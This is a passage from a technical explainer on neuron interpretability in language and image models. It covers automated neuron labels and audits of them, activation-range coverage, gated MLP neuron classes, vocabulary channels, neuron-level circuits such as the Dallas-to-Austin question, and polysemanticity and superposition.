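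The team acknowledged that a label describes a correlation between text and activations, without the mechanism behind it, so even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar text. A label also leaves out the neuron's effect. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the labels that should have been most reliable. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels.

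Their first test checked whether a neuron activates on everything its label covers and on nothing else. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put these into sentences and recorded the neuron's activation. They also searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the label. A manual check found over 95% of the test sentences valid, and the researchers removed the rest.

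| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Precision: of the words that fit the label, the share that activated the neuron | 0.64 |
| Recall: of the words that activated the neuron, the share that fit the label | 0.50 |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.56 |

One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to the word "most", activated in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels do contain information. But within this group, the correlation between the score from GPT-4 and F1 was −0.1, so a higher score didn't mean a more accurate label.

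The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote its labels from strong activations, and a very weak response to an unrelated word may matter little. Counting weak activations probably lowers recall, but it can't explain the failures of precision, where the neuron didn't activate at all on a word that fit its label.

A high score can hide such failures because the team at OpenAI calculated it from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". The top texts all contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all texts do, the chance is

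$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the score misses the error 99.5% of the time.

The second test was a causal one, using activation patching with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron encodes the year, copying its activation from a run on the same prompt with 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. They then patched groups of neurons in each layer, starting with those whose labels for the concept had the highest scores.

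On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test prompts worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so some neurons did matter for the tasks, but searching the labels didn't find them. Searching these labels is therefore a poor way to choose which neurons to edit. The labels may still correctly describe what activates the neurons, since they were never meant to describe effects.

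Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. Patching one neuron can still have a clear effect without changing the answer. For example, patching the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large closed half the gap between two prompts.

Huang and colleagues also questioned whether everyday language is precise enough for labelling neurons. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Another is "mentions of pizza and related food items", and more than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". They suggest that a programming language might be better.

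### What the strongest activations leave out

Even a perfect description of the top texts might cover little of what a neuron does. In Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the researchers measured how little, using an image classifier called ResNet-50. They ablated its neurons one at a time by setting them to zero, and recorded the effect on each of the 50,000 images in a standard test set. The impact $I(x)$ of a neuron on image $x$ averages its effects on accuracy and loss. If the images are in order from the highest activation to the lowest, the share of the impact that comes from the first $n$ is

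$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I(x_i)|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |I(x_i)|}$$

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images has, on average, almost nine times the impact of an average image, but there are too few of them to matter much in total. One popular labelling method for image models uses those 15, and another uses the top 100.

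These figures may overstate the importance of ordinary images, because the researchers set activations to zero instead of their average, which can disrupt the network even where a neuron carries no useful information. Still, the top images would have to be many times more important than they appear here for a label based on them alone to cover most of a neuron's effect.

Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also show different things from the top images. Neuron 136 in one of ResNet-50's last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs, so a label based on the top images misses the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, but different types of bird produce different levels of activation.

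Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\hat a(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, taken from either human labels or a model trained to match images with text. Suppose a neuron has the explanation 3 × skiing + 1 × dog. For a clear picture of a skier, with probabilities of 0.9 for skiing and 0 for dog, the predicted activation is 2.7. For a clear picture of a dog, it is 0.9. The researchers fit the weights to the neuron's whole range of activations, adding up to ten concepts one at a time as long as each noticeably improves the fit.

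They tested the explanations on 10,000 new images, using a different image–text model to estimate the probabilities. For ResNet-50, the predicted and true activations had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The method also beat earlier ones on four other image models, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.50.

A second measure, which Bills and colleagues had also proposed, replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one and measures how much this changes the network's results. If the average damage from using the neuron's mean activation is $D_{mean}$ and the damage from using the prediction is $D_{pred}$, the score is

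$$1 - \frac{D_{pred}}{D_{mean}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the mean. The linear explanations averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method. They reveal a second role that the top images don't show, such as neuron 136's response to dogs, but they are still far from a complete account of what these neurons do. A later section covers methods that split a neuron into several meanings.

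### Trained describers

In 2024, the research lab Transluce published labels for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much newer model than GPT-2. Choi and colleagues kept the three steps that Bills and colleagues used but trained models for them. Their explainer writes 25 candidate labels for each neuron, a simulator scores them, and they keep the label with the highest score. They trained the explainer on the highest-scoring labels from an earlier round.

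It is important to write many candidate explanations because their quality varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one described word fragments like "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", while the worst was a vague phrase about technical information. The texts that activated the neuron most were in several languages and had no shared topic.

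The whole job cost about \$21,000, or less than 5 cents per neuron. The human expert in the study took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace would need about 27,500 hours to label them all. On a test with 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Because the simulator had learned from automatic labels and might favour their style, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with one without that training. The scores dropped to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

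These averages are far higher than the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but the two studies used different models, texts and simulators. Choi and colleagues also calculated their scores from 20 top texts for every five random ones. They acknowledge that the labels don't represent a neuron's lower activations, and that some neurons labelled "bible" activate on text that has nothing to do with the Bible. Automation has made labels cheap to produce and about as good as an expert's at describing top texts, but the weaknesses the audit found could remain.

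### Better tests of a label

Perhaps the most common test of a label is to show people the neuron's top inputs and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. If a neuron responds only to spaniels, the label "animal" would still pass, because every top image contains an animal. The paper puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework and checks whether their scores change when the concept labels change a lot. Tests that use only top activations fail this check. So do tests that mix top inputs with random ones, which both OpenAI and Transluce used to get their headline scores.

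The obvious remedy is to check labels on inputs from the whole range of activations, but this is expensive because most inputs barely activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cuts the cost about 30-fold for image models by choosing the most informative inputs and correcting for that choice afterwards. Checking each label still takes three raters and 180 inputs and costs about \$2.20, almost 50 times what Transluce paid to write one. The paper reports an expected error of 20 to 25% in the measured correlation.

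Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, do without labels. They measure how steadily a neuron contributes to its own layer's output across a whole subject, such as maths problems. If $\hat d$ is the direction of the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream at a token, scaled to length 1, a neuron with activation $a$ gets the score

$$e = a\,(w_{out} \cdot \hat d)$$

Suppose the layer adds (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron that contributed (1, 0) to this total scores 0.6, and one that contributed (−1, 0) scores −0.6. The scores of all the layer's neurons add up to 5. Wang and colleagues then average each neuron's scores over many tokens and subtract a margin that is larger when the scores vary more, so a neuron that contributes strongly to a few problems and not at all to the rest ranks low.

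They tested the ranking on Qwen3-4B by zeroing the top 1% of MLP neurons for maths in each layer, after excluding neurons that also ranked high on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 129% on maths problems, 25% on code and less than 3% on Wikipedia. The exclusion partly explains the small rise on Wikipedia, so code is the fairer comparison, and the neurons are still clearly more important for maths than for code.

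In another experiment, they ranked neurons on Python comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops. Switching off ten neurons per layer reduced the solutions that used a comprehension from 55 to 16, and most of those 16 still worked. This is better causal evidence than Huang and colleagues found for GPT-4's labels. But it concerns groups of neurons, and a high score for maths doesn't show what in a maths problem activates the neuron. RACE can therefore find neurons that matter for a subject, but it can't check whether "days of the week" is the right label for one of them.

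### Finding neurons from the weights

All these methods depend on activation datasets. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, instead worked almost entirely from the weights of GPT-2 Small to find first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, such as its subject or dialect.

To do this, Gibson had to account for attention. The softmax function calculates a head's attention shares by dividing by a total over the whole text, so the contribution of a word like "colour" depends on every other word and can't be calculated from the weights alone. But six of the first layer's twelve heads spread their attention widely, mostly regardless of what the tokens are. For these heads, the total is fairly similar from one text to another, so Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant.

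With the total fixed, the six heads' combined contribution to neuron $j$, before the nonlinear function, is approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is the weight that the heads give to that position, and $c_j(t)$ is a number for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, which Gibson calculates from the weights. Suppose $c_j$ is 4 for "colour", −4 for "color" and 0 for everything else, and the heads weight ten tokens equally. A passage with "colour" twice then adds 0.8 to the neuron's total, and one with "color" twice subtracts 0.8.

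A researcher can sort the vocabulary by $c_j$ and read both ends of the list. For neuron 704, the highest tokens include "UK", "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "NHS", and the lowest include "favor", "color", "mom", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. It never activated on the calibration text, so an activation dataset made from that text would have revealed nothing about what it does. Gibson reports hundreds of context-sensitive neurons, including ones for astronomy, religion and computer code.

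This largely avoids the BERT illusion, because the list covers every token in the model's vocabulary, regardless of which texts the researcher collected. A person or a language model still has to name what the listed tokens have in common, so the label can describe a pattern that isn't there.

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and compared the predicted contribution of the six heads with the true one. For the median neuron, the correlation was 0.95 and the prediction left 14% of the variance unexplained. These figures are much better than those for any of the written labels, but they aren't directly comparable because they cover only what the six heads add when the current token is "the". A neuron's actual activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. The approximation is worse for texts with an unusual share of common words like "the"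 and "of". For example, it consistently underestimates the contribution to the religion neuron on Bible passages. A calibration text from the same domain might help.

The method also doesn't extend easily to most of the network or to many other models. In later layers, the inputs are no longer just tokens and positions. In models that encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, a head may favour different words at different distances, so no single number per token describes what the head does.

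### Which parts carry over to new models and new text

The labelling procedure is one of the most reusable methods in this field, and researchers have applied it to new models without first having to understand them. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes it as widely adopted, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers used a similar approach to label features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Transluce applied it to a model with a different kind of neuron, and Oikarinen and Weng adapted the simulation step to images.

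The labels don't carry over to a new model, so each of its neurons needs a new one. Even within GPT-2 XL, neurons with similar labels aren't necessarily interchangeable. For each of 300 labels, Huang and colleagues took the 16 neurons with the most similar labels and trained a simple classifier to detect the labelled concept from their activations. These classifiers reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for classifiers using 16 random neurons.

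A label may not hold on new text even for the same neuron, as happened with neuron 221, although the label "JavaScript" did hold for the shared neuron that Dravid and colleagues tested. Testing a label on several collections helps, but collections differ in subject, style and vocabulary at the same time, so when a label fails, it's unclear which of these it depended on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a more controlled test for learned features. It takes a feature that activates on a sentence and checks whether the feature also activates on a rewording of that sentence and on a Serbian translation, in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. If the label describes a meaning, the feature should activate on all of them.

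## Neurons in the gated layers of newer language models

Most of the best-known explanations of language-model neurons come from GPT-2. Newer open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

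The neuron then adds $a \cdot w_{out}$ to the stream, as in GPT-2. Swish is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth version of ReLU that dips to about −0.28 when $z$ is slightly negative. (Gemma uses GELU, which has a similar shape.) Swish acts only on the gate sum, $w_{gate} \cdot x$. The input sum, $w_{in} \cdot x$, doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, so it can be strongly positive or negative.

| Gate sum | Input sum | Swish of the gate sum | Activation |
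|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

If the output weights resemble the vector for "cat", this neuron promotes "cat" when the two sums have the same sign and suppresses it when they have opposite signs. When the gate sum is far below zero, the neuron does almost nothing.

This complicates the usual ways of explaining a neuron. Logit attribution still shows which tokens the neuron affects, but not whether it raises or lowers their logits. The sign of the output weights is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A list of the texts with the highest activations leaves out those where the activation is strongly negative. Researchers also have to interpret two input vectors and one output vector, and work out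 how the three combine.

### Comparing what a neuron detects with what it adds

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by the cosine similarities between these three vectors. They treat two vectors as related if the similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Random vectors with thousands of entries have a similarity close to 0, so this threshold is far beyond chance. There are six classes:

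| Class | $w_{out}$ and $w_{in}$ | $w_{out}$ and $w_{gate}$ | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related | Adds more of a direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Does so only if the gate detects something else |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Removes some of a direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Does so only if the gate detects something else |
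| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the input sum |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Adds a direction unlike either one it detects |

For example, suppose $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ both represent the word "review", and $w_{gate}$ represents the expectation that a verb comes next. This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens "review" if that word is already a candidate, and pushes the residual stream further from "review" if the stream already points away from it.

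The classification needs only the weights, so it can be applied to every neuron in a model. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they detect, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. The remaining 75% have orthogonal output, so for most neurons the class mainly rules out functions rather than identifying one. Many of these neurons still tend to add what they detect, with similarities that are positive but below the threshold.

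### What recurs across models

Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, when neurons in the early-middle layers write to a direction they detect, they most often do so by conditional enrichment. The median similarity between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in these layers and falls below zero in the last layers, where depletion becomes more common.

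Other patterns vary from model to model. The first layer looks quite different, and only some models, including OLMo, have a large group of conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers. The older models differ more. In GPT-2, neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the early layers, and a study of the OPT models also found early neurons that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. In Llama models, depletion neurons tend to be in the later layers.

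However, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model partly shares GPT-2's puzzling link between how often a neuron activates and how nearly opposite its input and output weights are. Gerstner and Schütze found that the more often a neuron's gate sum is positive in OLMo, the lower the similarity between its $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ tends to be. The neurons involved sit at different depths in the two models.

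The reason the classes change with depth is less certain. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related information early on, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that depletion neurons later remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested this with ablations.

### Six neurons in OLMo-7B

They also studied one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B. All six are in the last few layers and strongly affect a small set of tokens, so they should be easier to interpret than most. The enrichment neuron strengthens "review" where a review is about to begin, such as after the description of an e-book. The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when words like "today" and "nowadays" are likely, apparently because "these days" would also fit.

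The conditional enrichment neuron, 28.9766, promotes "well", most strongly after "Oh". Its gate and input vectors are unrelated, yet both seem to detect "well", which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In a two-dimensional example, let the gate vector be $(1,0)$, the input vector $(0,1)$ and the vector for "well" $(1,1)$. The gate and input vectors are at right angles, but each has a similarity of 0.71 with "well". Only the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive can produce strong positive activations, whereas half of the plane could if both vectors were $(1,0)$. The neuron therefore detects "well" more precisely, which may be why most neurons in these models have gate and input vectors nearly at right angles.

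The depletion neuron, 31.9634, shows how misleading a label from the weights can be. Its output vector resembles "again", and both input vectors point away from "again". Because the input vectors are similar, we would expect the two sums to have the same sign most of the time. The activations that Gerstner and Schütze recorded show otherwise:

- In 67.7% of cases, the gate sum is positive and the input sum is negative. The activation is then negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". In the strongest cases, the next word is usually a similar adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead".
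- In 17.3% of cases, both sums are negative. The activation is then positive, so the neuron promotes "again". In the strongest cases, "again" is often the right next word, as after "once".

The activations in the second group never exceed 1.58, because Swish turns a negative gate sum into a small number. The neuron's extremes elsewhere are 3.48 and −5.12, so an ordinary list of top activations would leave out its most interpretable behaviour. In this group, the neuron also strengthens a word that is already likely, which is the opposite of what "depletion" suggests.

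### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

Many neurons affect several unrelated sets of tokens, which makes a list of their top tokens hard to interpret. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating these sets. It relies on vocabulary kurtosis, which is high when a vector mainly affects a few tokens. Earlier research had identified neurons that each encode a single concept. The median neuron in this group had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

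Given a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that has a more sharply peaked effect on the vocabulary but still resembles $w$. It minimises

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \text{Kurt}(W_U v)\right) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims and a bell curve has kurtosis 0. To keep the length fixed, the method reflects $w$ in a mirror and adjusts the mirror's angle step by step. (Despite the name, a single reflection worked as well as a true rotation.) It then hides the tokens that stand out most and searches again, 50 times in all. The results are called vocabulary channels. Hiding the tokens is essential. Without it, 20 searches mostly found the same channel and accounted for 19% of the vector's length, compared with 78% when the tokens were hidden.

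The channels help explain neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which activates positively on code and formal text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so either subject can open the gate, and the input sum then determines the sign. The output vector has channels for both cases, so the neuron promotes words like "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative.

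ROTATE finds the channels using only the model's weights. But Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and from texts that activate it, so their tests of the descriptions depend on data. They tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The faithfulness test used 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't, all written by a language model. The channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the completeness test, a language model received a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The comparison method used the 15 directions learned by sparse autoencoders that were most similar to the neuron's gate vector.

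| | ROTATE | Best autoencoder result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 46–71% | 34–49% | 17–25% |
| Completeness | 49–60% | 41–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested, although many of its channels failed the faithfulness test. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE because it produces up to 50 channels designed for one neuron, while the autoencoders learned their directions from the whole residual stream and supplied only 15.

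A causal test removed one channel at a time from the gate vector. If $v$ has length one, this changes the gate sum from $w \cdot x$ to

$$w \cdot x - (w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$$

The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. Part of this contrast follows from the set-up, because a text "matches" the channel for which $v \cdot x$ is largest, which also makes the subtracted term large. The test of the output vectors depends less on the set-up. Avrahamy and colleagues put a neuron's output vector into the model in place of a token and had the model generate text from it. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90% less frequent in the generated text, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

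The ROTATE paper also combined its channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with Transluce's automated labels for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the texts with the highest activations, they nearly tied with a simpler method that summarises a neuron's top texts and top tokens. But every text in this test activated the neuron, so the test, like earlier ones that use only top inputs, did not penalise descriptions that were too broad.

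ROTATE can find only directions that affect a small set of tokens, so it would miss the role of an entropy neuron, which writes to directions that barely affect any token. The procedure works on both Gemma and Llama. Researchers can reuse it but not the explanations, because each neuron gets its own channels. They also have more to interpret than before, since a neuron has three weight vectors, each with dozens of channels.

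### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, start from a behaviour and look for the neurons that produce it. One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", although the nearest noun is plural.

Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with its average and calculated

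$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all neurons averaged. If these give differences of 4 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the preference for the correct verb.

To choose the neurons, they compared each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. They multiplied the change in a neuron's activation by an estimate of how much that activation affects $m$. They estimated this effect with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each sentence. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

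About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, although researchers had widely assumed that the feature circuits would be much smaller.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the 4,096 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of the activations of the neurons inside the layer. Circuits built from those numbers were about 100 times as large. Like the positions in the BERT study, those numbers have no nonlinear function of their own.

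### From Dallas to Austin

Another task was to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from the city to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer, then picked out 23 whose Transluce labels seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used transcoders to find the same six kinds of component in a different model.

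Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 of layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 such questions.

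Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer and only then consulted the labels. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the audit of GPT-4's labels, where choosing neurons by label usually worked no better than choosing them at random. The label for neuron 8079 describes where it activates, which is on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers learned what the neuron does there by changing its activation.

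A neuron can be useful in a circuit even if nobody can describe everything it does. Neuron 9005 in Gemma, for example, responds to both minus signs and "until". If a set of prompts contains no code or mathematics, its response to minus signs never affects the answers, and "responds to until" may be all we need to know. But that explanation holds only for prompts like those. Neuron 8079 may do something else in a novel or a computer program, and we can't rule that out from the experiments on capitals.

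The 23 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of the 257 that mattered for the Dallas question. The other 234 had measurable effects but are not included in the six-part account.

### Describing neurons by their causes and effects

Sorting neurons by hand doesn't scale to hundreds of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate it by describing each neuron with two lists, which together make up its attribution profile. The input list estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each earlier token. The output list estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of each likely answer. For a token $i$ with embedding $x_i$ and an answer $j$, the entries are

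$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial a}$$

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2 on the Dallas question, of which 1.5 comes from "Dallas" and 0.5 from "state", and it adds 0.6 to the logit for "Austin". The output list includes effects through later layers and at later tokens, which logit attribution omits.

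Earlier tokens matter because the token on which a neuron activates may have little to do with why it activates. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons' activations only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions later in the text. At more than half of the positions they checked, the largest first-layer contribution to the next token came from a neuron at an earlier position. However, the profiles leave out the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which receives most of the attribution in later layers.

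ADAG groups neurons only if both of their lists are similar, so it combines the input and output similarities using the harmonic mean. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. A language model then writes separate descriptions of what activates each group and what the group promotes. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and those of outputs scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic scores were the best of 20 attempts per group, which gave the language model an advantage.

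With all groups active, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Setting the same group to zero in a question about California changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California", so the label holds for at least one other state.

The evidence that the model first identifies the state is less consistent. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, but switching off the corresponding group for Los Angeles left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. When the 25 groups listed for the Dallas question were switched off one at a time, "Austin" stayed at or above 87% for 23 of them. Some groups may compensate when another is switched off.

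## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model from Anthropic activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and the obvious way to describe either is to list what activates it.

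A complete account of such a neuron would list what it responds to, trace what causes each response, and explain what the neuron contributes to the output in each case. It would also have to cover weak activations as well as strong ones, since Oikarinen and Weng found that the two often come from very different inputs.

The contribution is puzzling because a neuron's output weights are the same whatever activates it. Anthropic's neuron promotes the same tokens in a Korean sentence as in an HTTP request. The model has only one layer, so no later neuron can tell these contexts apart, and other contributions to the logits have to outweigh the neuron's effect on tokens that don't fit. InceptionV1 has later neurons that take input from 4e:55, but they may be polysemantic too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between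 them represents 25 possible connections.

### Three features in two neurons

The best-known explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data, including one that has to fit five features into two dimensions.

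Here is an invented case with three features and two neurons, whose activations are $n_1$ and $n_2$. Korean text activates neuron 1, an HTTP request activates neuron 2, and a citation activates both. Later parts of the network can recover the features with

$$\text{Korean} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2) \qquad \text{HTTP} = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1) \qquad \text{citation} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

| The text contains | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Korean | HTTP | Citation |
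|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An HTTP request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A citation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean and an HTTP request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who studied only neuron 1 would have to describe it as responding to "Korean text or citations". No simpler description would cover both, because Korean text and citations have nothing in common except this neuron. But each feature has a simple description as a pattern across both neurons.

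The last row of the table shows an error by the network. When Korean and an HTTP request occur together, the network detects a citation that isn't there. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, this error occurs in only one text in 10,000, a small drawback compared with the benefit of storing a third feature. If each occurred in half of all texts, the error would occur in a quarter of them. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

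### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also have several triggers with no hidden pattern behind them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text is always in one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C or D, and each context has its own correct next token.

If the neuron activates only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron activates in both A and B, the model must always guess between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The layer doesn't record whether the context is A or B, so no method could separate them by examining its activations, and "A or B" is the complete description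 of what activates this neuron.

The Anthropic team hoped to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which few neurons are active at once. Even when they allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Researchers have proposed other causes too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes "incidental" polysemanticity, where a network mixes features even though it has enough neurons to keep them apart. It also mentions dropout and correlations in the training data. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) lists noise during training and L1 regularisation (a penalty on the absolute size of numbers in the network) as further causes.

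### What a list of triggers could mean

When a researcher can only explain a neuron with a list of seemingly unrelated things, the neuron may have several separate triggers, it may respond to one concept that nobody has recognised, or it may be one of many neurons that together represent several features. Testing each possibility requires different evidence.

Neurons sometimes detect concepts that researchers don't recognise at first. Olah and colleagues, for example, were initially confused by neurons that turned out to detect a change from coarse to fine pattern. Similarly, 4e:55 might detect pairs of round shapes, since cats have two eyes and cars have two headlights. To test this, one could show the network pairs of round shapes on something that is neither a cat nor a car and check whether the neuron activates. Feature visualisation is already evidence against the idea, because the pictures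 optimised to activate 4e:55 contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, most of which are irrelevant to detecting round pairs.

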